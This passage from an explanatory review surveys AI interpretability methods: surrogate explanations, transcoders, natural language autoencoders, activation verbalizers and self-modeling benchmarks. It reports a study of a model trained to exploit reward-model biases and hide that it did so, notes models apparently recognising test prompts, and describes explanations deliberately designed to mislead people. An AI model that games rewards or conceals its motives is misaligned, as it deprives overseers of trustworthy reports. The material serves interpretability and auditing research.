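| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The random noise did almost no harm, as the theory predicts. Labels from the three AI models did a great deal of harm, but this was hard to see because the trained last step still got nearly everything right. Grounding DINO, an object detector, often missed concepts that were present. A detector with this flaw can still be right about the many images that lack a concept, which probably explains how concept accuracy could be 85 percent when accuracy under the correct rule was 4 percent.

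Strictly speaking, random flips of yes-or-no labels do not meet the condition, because every flip goes against the true label, so the errors are related to the concept and to any activation that tracks it. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the ideal scores are 0.75 when the concept is present and 0.25 when it is absent, instead of 1 and 0. These scores are still on the correct side of 0.5, so the correct rule still works.

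The concept directions learned from the noisy labels produced scores that were 98 percent accurate, yet they were almost at right angles to the reference directions learned from true labels, with a cosine similarity of 0.02. This suggests that quite different directions can produce nearly the same scores, although the reference directions may have come from a different fitting procedure.

Developers can use imperfect concept labels, provided the mistakes follow no pattern, but that seems hard to achieve. The errors of all three labelling models were correlated with the network's activations, both on the artificial images and on photographs of birds. Measuring this correlation requires true labels, and it is not a reliable guide by itself, since Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation of the three but did worst under the correct rule.

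A mismatch between images is easier to detect. When the concept examples come from another dataset, a developer can train a simple classifier to tell the two sets of images apart by their activations. The better the classifier separated the two sets, the worse the concept scores carried over, with a correlation above 0.9 on the artificial images and above 0.85 on the birds. This check needs no concept labels for the new images.

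### The same outputs from different features

Even a surrogate that reproduces every output may use different features from the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove this in *How do I fool you?* with two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that are equal in every record. The model outputs yes when *x*₂ is at least zero, and the explanation outputs yes when *x*₁ is at least zero. Their outputs always match on these data, but the explanation uses a feature the model ignores. Only a record in which the two features differed could reveal the mismatch.

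They then built a realistic case from the records of about 32,000 American defendants released on bail. Their classifier used race and gender to predict who would flee or reoffend, and ignored previous jail terms and missed court dates. They fitted three explanations to it and showed each of 41 law students either the classifier itself or one of the explanations. They then asked the students whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it.

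| What the student saw | Agreement with the classifier | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation using race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation using none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation using jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten students each, but the differences between them are very large. Rudin's COMPAS example is the reverse case, in which the surrogate used race and the original model may not have. Lakkaraju and Bastani designed their explanations to mislead, so the result does not show how often explanations mislead when they aren't designed to. It does show that an explanation can mislead people even when it agrees with the model 98 percent of the time.

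*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) rules such cases out by defining an explanation as faithful only if it contains every condition of a rule that the model applied. If the rule is "income below $5,000", the explanation "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under" counts as faithful. The bail explanation would fail this standard, but an explanation padded with irrelevant conditions would pass, so the definition enforces only half of the omission rule. The definition also requires a model that consists of readable rules.

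Similar failures occur when researchers look inside a network. A transcoder replaces one of a network's layers and is trained to reproduce the layer's outputs from its inputs, using only a few active components at a time. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) studied a layer that only removes minus signs from a list of numbers. About 5 percent of the training inputs were the same list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a component just for that list, because training favored using one active component over three. Its output was correct, but the layer itself does not treat that list differently from any other.

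If the first number in the repeated list rises slightly, only the first output of the real layer changes, but the transcoder's special component changes all three outputs. When Olah also trained the transcoder to match the layer's responses to small changes, the special component disappeared. Olah calls these results very preliminary.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related problem with replacements that span all of a network's layers. In a small logical network whose workings the researchers knew, such a replacement could turn a multi-step calculation into a sum of single steps. Its outputs matched the network's, but the intermediate steps were gone. The usual penalty for having too many active components encouraged this. In larger models, even the outputs may not match. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an 18-layer language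 model whose full replacement gave the same top prediction on only about half of the prompts. Researchers can make the two match exactly on a particular prompt, but they do it by adding corrections for the replacement's errors.

Sparse autoencoders, the best method in the SURF comparison, have a similar weakness. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested four types on artificial data with known components. Three accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true components. Transcoders, which imitate what a layer does instead of rebuilding its activations, seem to work better. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), the components they found had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones, compared with 0.47 for sparse autoencoders.

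*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that judging a replacement model by its outputs can teach us no more than studying behaviour can, however readable the replacement's parts are. This is true of the replacement alone, but researchers can also alter one of its components inside the original network and check whether the output changes as predicted. The tracing behind the addition example used a cross-layer transcoder as the replacement, so its account of the lookup table depends on these interventions as well as on matching outputs.

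## Separate explainers that read a model's activations

The components of a transcoder or sparse autoencoder are numbers, so someone has to work out what each one stands for. An activation verbalizer avoids this step because it is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary words.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

The most developed verbalizer comes from Anthropic, where Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one for each of three Claude models. An autoencoder compresses its input and then rebuilds it. In this case the compressed form is a few short passages of English. The system needs three copies of the same language model:

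1. The target model, which the researchers leave unchanged, supplies the activations.
2. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it.
3. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.

Training makes the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the real one:

loss = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

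Here *h* is the activation, *V*(*h*) the description and *R*(*V*(*h*)) the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions that led to small errors more likely in future. The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − loss ÷ average of ‖*h* − mean activation‖²

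A system that always guessed the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

An untouched copy of the target model writes nonsense when used as a verbalizer, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. For a warm start, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many snippets of text, focusing on what a language model must be thinking at the end of each snippet. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries. This brought the fraction explained to about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

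The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable English. In some early runs without the warm start, they turned into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from the initial style prevent this. But the warm start also means that the verbalizer is first trained on Claude's guesses about what another model is thinking.

### Why a good reconstruction can contain false sentences

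Suppose a verbalizer reads an activation from the end of the heart patient's profile and writes, "A cardiology case with a flat ST segment, which the model is discounting." The first half may be enough to rebuild the activation, so the reconstruction may be no worse if the second half is false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues more generally that a description can identify an activation without correctly describing what the activation does, and that identifying it is enough for reconstruction.

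A high score can also come from repeating the input. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave a reconstructor the last 12 tokens (words or parts of words) of the text instead of a description. Its reconstructions explained 64 percent of the variance in a small Qwen model's activations. An autoencoder that read activations from the same 12 positions explained about 80 percent.

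Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested which claims a reconstruction depends on by taking descriptions from a publicly released verbalizer for another Qwen model and changing one specific claim at a time to a false alternative. Only about 2 percent of the 1,517 claims made a detectable difference to the reconstruction. However, the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. If it missed specific facts at the same rate, the true figure would still be only about 7.5 percent. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm to the reconstructions, but masking the content words made them much worse, so they seem to depend on the gist of a description. Many of the specific facts were barely present in the activations, so the verbalizer could not have read them there.

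Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on template stories in which every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed what Dingeto calls private codes. For example, the verbalizer might write "mirror" whenever a story contained a lamp, and the reconstructor would learn that "mirror" meant a lamp. Between 53 and 89 percent of the coded claims affected the reconstruction, compared with 8 to 23 percent when the reconstructor was trained separately.

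Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the Claude descriptions by paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse. This is good evidence against codes in the phrasing or layout, but it doesn't rule out Dingeto's kind of code, because a false noun is still there after translation.

The Claude verbalizers produce some false claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller Claude model extract the checkable claims from many descriptions and compare them with the text. Claims about broad themes were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several positions were true more often than the rest. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting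 a false one. Yet the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, so training favored true claims only weakly, if at all.

Bazzani and Mossing had another model reward the explainer's true claims and penalise its false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Doing it only in a short final phase made the checkable claims substantially more accurate without much loss of detail. But the scoring rules ignore claims about the explained model's inner state, which matter most in explaining a decision, because nobody can check them against the text.

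They also found that longer training can make descriptions less useful. All their measures improved over the first 100 rounds. Over the next 400, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem or to indicate when a book was written.

### What the descriptions have helped to find

Because of these errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions to form hypotheses and check them by other means. In one check, Claude Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

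The researchers rewrote the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, scaled up the difference, and added it to the model's own activation at that point. About half the time, the model then changed its rhyme as intended. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Some of the other lines were garbled.

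So the activation at the line break did affect the rhyme, and the reconstructor translated words into activations accurately enough to change it. The experiment doesn't confirm the rest of the description, which included an invented line about a white jacket. Adding a "mouse" direction might also make the word "mouse" more likely even if the model hadn't planned anything.

A second experiment avoided that problem. Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. The researchers edited descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised. Adding the resulting difference made odd answers more common than adding a random direction did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description had captured a belief about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*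 offers a weaker reading, in which the edit acts like a new instruction and the activation might represent the task or a leaning toward one kind of answer. The experiment does not show which reading is correct. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

The most useful result so far concerns a fault in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to Russian well before the prompt mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such conversations, the descriptions kept referring to the language the model would later use and almost never to other foreign languages. This led the researchers to suspect a cause they had not thought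 of before, that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, so the evidence for this cause does not rest on the verbalizer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran an auditing test. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained on invented documents, including a supposed Oxford paper about 52 biases in the reward models used to train chatbots. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor had to find the common motive behind the odd behaviour. Anthropic reports that auditors with the verbalizer but no access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for auditors with other tools. The verbalizer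 helped them connect a behaviour to its motive but did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

Some uses have no such independent check. On a popular set of programming problems, descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations suggested that the model identified the prompt as a test 26 percent of the time, compared with under 1 percent in real conversations. The figure fell, as expected, when the researchers made prompts more realistic, but it would also have fallen if the activations registered only that a prompt looked artificial.

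### Training an explainer on a classifier's hidden state

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to classifiers that take a picture and a text, such as those that flag offensive memes. These classifiers output only a category, with no explanation. CAuSE feeds the classifier's hidden state, the activations just before its final part, to GPT-2, which writes an explanation. During training, another network turns GPT-2's output back into a hidden state, from which a second classifier must reproduce the original classifier's answer.

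The researchers train GPT-2 to write explanations like those in the dataset. People wrote these explanations, except those for the memes, which GPT-4o wrote and people checked. The researchers also train the second classifier to give the same answers as the original, to have similar weights, and to still agree with the original after an interchange intervention, in which they replace a random fifth of the values inside each classifier with values from another input. Training for agreement after the intervention is meant to make the explainer copy how the original classifier works as well as its answers.

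To test CAuSE, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues altered the hidden state until the original classifier changed its answer and checked whether the explainer's answer changed to match. The score combines the rate of agreement with the share of cases in which the explainer gave a usable answer at all. These are the results for memes, out of 100:

| Classifier | Imitating explanations only | Also matching answers | Full CAuSE |
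|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP+MFB | 18.2 | 10.5 | 52.7 |
| VisualBERT | 38.9 | 40.7 | 51.5 |
| FLAVA | 4.5 | 45.2 | 25.1 |
| Qwen-VL | 55.4 | 65.6 | 66.0 |

Full CAuSE beat both simpler versions in 10 of 12 combinations of classifier and dataset. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove that the explainer matches the classifier under interventions if training fully succeeds, but the scores would then be close to 100.

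This test compares answers, so it doesn't check the reasons. When asked whether a picture showed a storm, one classifier answered yes, and CAuSE's explanation was "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier used a shortcut. That may be right, and trying a colour version of the same picture would test this directly. The second classifier can also use information that a person reading the explanation never sees, because it receives GPT-2's scores for every word in the model's vocabulary.

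Two people rated 150 explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. They judged that CAuSE's explanations justified the classifier's answers slightly better than those from the version that only imitated explanations (2.49 against 2.29), but were slightly less fluent (2.79 against 3.09).

### The objection that verbalizers only read the text

Verbalizers predate natural language autoencoders. Patchscopes, the tool that NeuroFaith used, inserts an activation into a prompt and has a language model continue it, usually with no special training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations, using examples where the text that produced the activations supplies the answer. Activation oracles extend this to arbitrary questions. Being able to ask questions makes these tools convenient, but a question can also lead the model to guess. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues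 trained their own oracles, rewording the question moved scores up or down by about 10 percent, and the oracles confidently made up answers.

An activation holds much of the text that produced it, so a verbalizer might recover that text, answer from its own general knowledge, and reveal nothing else about the target model. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this text-inversion objection in three ways.

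They first repeated a standard test in which the target model reads about a subject and the verbalizer has to name a related fact, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or a star's constellation. For comparison, they gave the same language model the text and the question, with no activations. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of question.

| What the model received | Llama 3 | Ministral |
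|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Activations, with LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Activations, with Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The target and the verbalizer were versions of the same model, and both had learned that the United States uses the dollar. So a good score on this test is not evidence that a verbalizer has learned anything about the target model beyond its input.

The second experiment tested whether activations hold enough of the text for this shortcut to work. Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations. They then gave the rebuilt text, without the activations, to an ordinary Llama 3. When the text was rebuilt from the activations at every position, Llama 3's average accuracy was again 0.64, the same as LIT's. When it was rebuilt from a single activation, accuracy was about 0.3, somewhat below Patchscopes. But Patchscopes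 had one attempt for each layer of the verbalizer and was counted as right if any attempt contained the answer. With one attempt, it averaged about 0.1. These results show that a verbalizer could work by recovering the text, but not that LIT or Patchscopes does.

The third experiment gave the two models different knowledge. Li and colleagues invented people with home countries and favourite foods, drinks, sports, games and kinds of music, then trained the target model, but not the verbalizer, on their biographies. When the details fitted stereotypes about the names, LIT gave the right country 72 percent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people, its accuracy fell to 3 percent, and its answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the target had learned. When the details were invented too, both methods scored zero on everything.

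In another version with fewer possible answers, the researchers taught the invented details to the verbalizer as well. The table gives averages over the six kinds of detail.

| Who had learned the invented details | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both models | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Verbalizer only | 0.27 | 0.37 |

In the last row, the target had not learned the details, so a faithful verbalizer would have scored zero, but both methods did about as well as when it had learned them. This is strong evidence that the answers contained the verbalizers' own knowledge, presented as the target's. A user could not tell, because the answers would look the same in either case.

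The experiments used models with about 8 billion weights and activations from the first 15 of Llama's 32 layers. A fact the target had learned may appear only in later layers, which could explain some of the zeros but not the last row.

Li and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders, but the objection could apply to them too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on the five tests they used to track training. In the auditing test, the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it too had learned from the invented documents and might have produced the Oxford paper from that training rather than from the activations. However, a verbalizer that read a later layer did not mention reward models, though it had presumably learned from the same documents, so the activations seem to have made a difference.

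### A secret that is not in the text

To answer the text-inversion objection, an experiment needs cases where the text is the same and the models differ. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues ran one in September 2026, reported in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They trained three versions of each of four open models to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") but never say it. They then applied the verbalizers that Anthropic's researchers had released for the original models, without training them further.

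The descriptions contained the secret word at 14 to 27 percent of positions, although the word appeared in the text of only 3 of 384 conversations. In the part of the conversation that was identical for all three versions of a model, the descriptions for each version contained that version's own word at 12 to 25 percent of positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8 percent.

A verbalizer that only recovered the text or relied on its own knowledge would have written the same thing for all three versions, because the text and the verbalizer were the same each time. The difference must have come from the activations, which refutes the claim that verbalizers can only describe the input. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activations from those of a secret-keeping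 version and recovered the secret word for most of the models.

The test is easier in an important respect than the one with invented people. "Moon" is a common word that the verbalizer can already produce, and training had made it relevant to everything the model wrote, whereas the invented details were new to the verbalizer. A verbalizer may therefore be able to report which familiar concept is active in a model but not a fact that only the model has learned. For the heart patient, it might report that the model was representing age but miss an unusual rule about age that the model had learned from one hospital's records.

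Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, and the native language of an essay's writer. For nearly all of 32 ways of asking, it was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. So the activations held information that was missing from its answers when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a more capable model could find the information there. Some of Qwen3-8B's gain may come from the warm start, in which the verbalizer was trained on summaries by a stronger model.

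### Predicting what would change a decision

A secret word is very different from the reasons for a decision. *Would this change your answer?* tested verbalizers on decisions directly. An AI predictor received a conversation in which a model had behaved unexpectedly and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Researchers had already run every edit many times. They counted an edit as effective if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and ineffective if the change was 15 points or less.

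Some predictors could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. None of the three tools made predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone, for either of the two models studied. This held for predictors from three companies and after attempts to find better prompts and settings. The tools did influence the predictions, but the effects cancelled out. Some descriptions revealed something useful, such as an association the model had memorised, while others missed the cause or pointed to the wrong one.

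The autoencoder's descriptions almost always mentioned both the feature the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but they explicitly connected the two as cause and effect for only 0.6 percent of the effective edits. The predictor therefore had a list of things that were active in the model and had to guess which mattered.

Bazzani and Mossing had similar trouble when they used descriptions to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. After the first 100 rounds, neither longer training nor any of their improvements to the method raised the score. They suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, a better verbalizer would not help much with this question.

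This is compatible with the success in the auditing test, where researchers had trained the model to have one hidden motive that caused dozens of behaviours. An ordinary mistake may depend on a single phrase in one prompt, and changing that phrase is an easier and more reliable way to check than using a verbalizer.

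## Training models to explain their decisions more accurately

Developers can also try to train a model to explain its own decisions more accurately, without building a separate explainer. This training needs examples of correct explanations, but nobody knows the true reasons for most of a model's decisions. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by first training models to make decisions for reasons the researchers had chosen.

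### Preferences with known weights

They used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and 100 characters who each faced one kind of choice. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options differed on the same five attributes every time, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute and took the option with the higher total:

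total for an option = the sum, over its five attributes, of weight × normalised value

Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for floor area and −60 for ceiling height, and two condos differ only in these attributes. A large condo with high ceilings, valued at 0.9 for area and 0.8 for height, scores 72 − 48 = 24. A smaller one with low ceilings, valued at 0.5 and 0.1, scores 40 − 6 = 34. Macbeth chooses the smaller condo, even though he likes space, because he dislikes high ceilings.

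The experiment had four steps:

1. Fine-tune each model (train it further) on 50 example choices per character, or 5,000 in all. The examples show which option the character chose but never the weights.
2. Have the model make 50 new choices for each character, and estimate by logistic regression the weights that best fit those choices.
3. In separate conversations, ask the model to consider a choice for the character and report only how heavily it weighs each attribute. Average ten such reports.
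4. Correlate the reported weights with the estimated ones.

The second step estimates the weights the model actually learned, which might differ from the ones the researchers intended. The estimated and intended weights correlated at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. Because the intended weights were random, the models could not guess them using common sense. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The models also could not infer their preferences from their earlier choices, since they never chose and reported in the same conversation.

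The researchers then fine-tuned the models a second time, on accurate reports. They showed the models the intended weights for half of the characters, tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. They also tested the models on 100 new characters with new kinds of choice, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. Neither round of fine-tuning had set these preferences, so the models inferred what such a character would want.

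| Correlation of reported and estimated weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained characters, reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained characters, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained characters, after training on reports too | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

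The rise from about zero to about one half is the most striking result, because the models had seen only choices and could still state the weights behind them. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two sets of numbers have in common. For GPT-4o, training on reports raised this share from 29 percent to 55 percent. The weights were estimated from only 50 choices per character, and errors in those estimates would lower these figures, so the reports may be somewhat more accurate than they look.

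The results for new characters are harder to interpret. A model that prefers cheap, healthy cereal for Jean Valjean could use common sense to guess those preferences from what most people want. Some of the improvement might also come from learning how to use the scale. An untrained model asked how heavily it weighs a refrigerator's noise might answer 70, meaning that noise matters a lot, when the correct answer is −70 because noise counts against a refrigerator. Training on examples with negative weights would correct this error for every kind of choice, without giving the model better information about its preferences.

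### The comparison with people

Psychologists have long disagreed about how well people can report the reasons for their own choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had to pick the best of several identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. But Morris and colleagues (2025) found that people could report quite accurately how much weight they gave to different factors in their choices. Plunkett and colleagues cite the correlation in that work, about 0.80, as the highest observed in people, and conclude that trained models reach a similar level.

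The comparison is between specially trained models and the best human result, so it is weak evidence about ordinary models or people. The two human findings are compatible because the shoppers had to think of the cause themselves, while people who report weights are given a list of attributes and say how much each one mattered.

The experiment with Macbeth differs from the planted-cue tests in the same way. A model that can give an accurate weight for ceiling height when asked may still leave a professor's opinion out of an explanation. Plunkett and colleagues note that they tested whether models can report an influence, while most earlier work tested whether models do so unprompted. A hospital might therefore ask a model directly how much the patient's age mattered, as well as asking for its reasons in general.

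### Nine questions about a model's own behaviour

Preferences between condos are a narrow test. In August 2026, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, published a much broader one. They use "self-modeling" for a model's ability to answer questions about its own behaviour, whatever information it draws on. Their benchmark asks nine kinds of question:

| Question to the model | Form of answer |
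|---|---|
| Would this edit to the prompt change your answer? | yes or no |
| How likely is this edit to change your answer? | number |
| Which of three edits is most likely to change it? | choice |
| Which part of the prompt, if removed, would change it most? | choice |
| What edit would change your answer? | text |
| What will you write in reply to this prompt? | text |
| How likely are you to answer this correctly? | number |
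| How confident did you say you were in your answer? | number |
| How likely is a certain feature to appear in your reply? | number |

The questions concern mathematics problems, programming tasks, requests that may be harmful, and questions about social stereotypes. The researchers found the right answers by running each model several times on these prompts and recording what it did.

A raw score can mislead. If edits change a model's answer only 5 percent of the time, a model that always predicts no change is right 95 percent of the time without knowing anything about particular edits. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor, which always gives the most common answer or, for numbers, the average:

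skill = model's score − dummy predictor's score

A skill of 0 means that the model's answers contain no information about the particular case, and a negative skill means they are worse than the dummy's. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147. Zeng and colleagues note that this is far from the maximum of 1, but no model could get close to 1 on this benchmark. On the four questions that ask for a number *r*, the score is 1 − (*r* − *g*)², where *g* is the true value. Always giving the average scores at least 0.75 on these questions, because numbers between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, so skill cannot exceed 0.25. The limits are 0.5 for yes-or-no questions and 0.67 for three-way choices, which puts the highest possible average at about 0.54, still well above DeepSeek-V3.1's result.

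More capable models did not consistently do better. Some small and mid-sized models had more skill than several of the strongest ones at judging whether an edit would change the answer.

### What the strongest models got wrong

One problem states that Grace weighs 125 pounds and that Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, and asks for their combined weight. The correct answer is 623 pounds. The researchers added a note that Alex's recorded weight "in this dataset" was 497 pounds, one pound less than his correct weight. With the note, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten. When asked whether the note would change their answer, both models answered that it would not, because they would rely on the stated relationship between the weights.

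Claude Opus 4.7 made the same prediction for the same reason, and its prediction was counted as correct because it adopted the false figure in only three of ten attempts. All three models seem to have described what a careful solver would do. Claude usually did behave that way, so its correct prediction is not much evidence of self-knowledge.

Other mistakes fit this pattern. Zeng and colleagues asked Claude how many hours two people need to finish a jigsaw puzzle, and told it to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. Claude ignored that instruction and answered one hour every time. But when asked which part of the prompt affected its answer most, it chose the instruction. The result actually depended on the request for an answer in hours. When that request was removed, Claude changed its answer every time, usually to 60, the time in minutes. A manipulative instruction looks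 more likely to sway a model than a unit of time does.

In another case, Claude had to write a function that finds how deeply brackets are nested. It estimated a 92 percent chance that its code would use at least one built-in function from a given list, since "max" is the usual way to keep track of the deepest level. Its code did so in only one of five attempts.

Some of the benchmark's correct answers are unreliable because they rest on few attempts. In one case, Claude had to say which of three additions to a question about bodybuilding substances would most affect whether it refused to answer. Claude chose a warning to assume the worst about the user. The benchmark's correct answer was an instruction to reply in a particular data format. That answer was based on one refusal in five attempts with that instruction and none with the other two additions, a difference that could easily be due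 to chance.

### Reinforcement learning on self-prediction

Zeng and colleagues then trained models on questions of this kind. They took prompts from about 100 public datasets, leaving out the four used in the benchmark. A helper model proposed edits meant either to change the target model's answer or to leave it alone. The target model answered the original and edited prompts, and the helper revised any edit that did not have the intended effect. The target model's actual behaviour became the correct answer for training, so the method requires no human explanations.

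The researchers used reinforcement learning, with a reward for accurate answers and a smaller one for the right format. Training on a mixture of questions raised average skill for all five models they tried: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 32 billion, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b.

Training on one kind of question often helped with others, but unevenly. In a harder version, models had to predict how an edit partway through a long conversation would change a judge's score of their later behavior, for example for signs of self-preservation. Training only on this version improved Llama and gpt-oss-20b on the main benchmark but made Qwen3 worse.

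The training method also mattered. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate correct answers, did not transfer reliably to other kinds of question, and adding reinforcement learning afterwards did not fix this. Plunkett and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning and did find transfer to new characters and choices, but their question always had the same form.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether models were drawing on special knowledge of themselves by asking trained models to predict each other's behaviour. Qwen, the stronger model, could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, the opposite of what would be expected if self-knowledge were behind the gains. When Qwen3 was paired with gpt-oss-20b, however, models had an advantage in predicting themselves on one kind of question. Zeng and colleagues conclude that success depends at least as much on a model's general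 ability as on whether it is describing itself.

They also made preliminary attempts to use the trained models' answers to find misbehaviour and improve prompts. The answers sometimes suggested useful hypotheses, but the effects were small. They warn that an accurate account of why a model refused a harmful request would also help someone trying to get around the refusal.

### Making the explanation fit the decision

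Other methods aim to improve the ordinary explanations that users see, rather than answers to specific questions about Macbeth's weights or the effects of edits. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) started from the same idea as CC-SHAP, that an explanation should draw on the same input words as the answer. CC-SHAP takes more than four minutes per example, so they estimated each word's importance with faster methods, mainly LIME. They compiled about 85,000 decisions and 428,000 explanations into the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank.

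For each decision, the model wrote five explanations. The researchers ranked the input words by their importance for the answer, did the same for each explanation, and compared the rankings:

score = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (*m*(*m*² − 1))

Here *m* is the number of words. Suppose a diagnosis depends most on age, then on cholesterol, then on chest pain, but its explanation ranks chest pain above cholesterol. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the score is 1 − 12 ÷ 24, or 0.5. Scores range from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

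The researchers used the highest-scoring of the five explanations as the preferred example and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which makes it more likely to write the preferred text relative to the rejected text. On common-sense questions, the average score of the 8-billion-weight Llama model rose from 0.182 to 0.206, and its accuracy hardly changed. Training the model only to imitate the preferred explanations lowered the score to 0.107, so the contrast with bad explanations seems to be essential.

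These gains are small, and they don't always come from better explanations. The trained Llama model scored 0.202 when it explained the original model's decisions, so most of its gain did come from better explanations. A smaller Llama model rose from 0.225 to 0.247 when it explained its own new decisions, but only to 0.227 when it explained the original model's, so the training seems mainly to have changed how the model made decisions. For a Qwen model, the average score of the worst explanations rose only from 0.1083 to 0.1087.

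A more serious problem is that the gains depend on how the researchers measured importance. Models trained with LIME's rankings did not generally improve when another method supplied the rankings, and vice versa. Admoni and colleagues compared LIME with a gradient-based method and found that the two picked the same best explanation about 20 percent of the time and overlapped by about 60 percent in their top three. They call this moderate agreement, but two random rankings of five explanations would agree about as often. A model trained to match one method's rankings has therefore not clearly become more faithful. The researchers reply that a second score, cosine similarity, also improved although they had not trained for it. But that score uses the same importance estimates, so it cannot show that the estimates are right.

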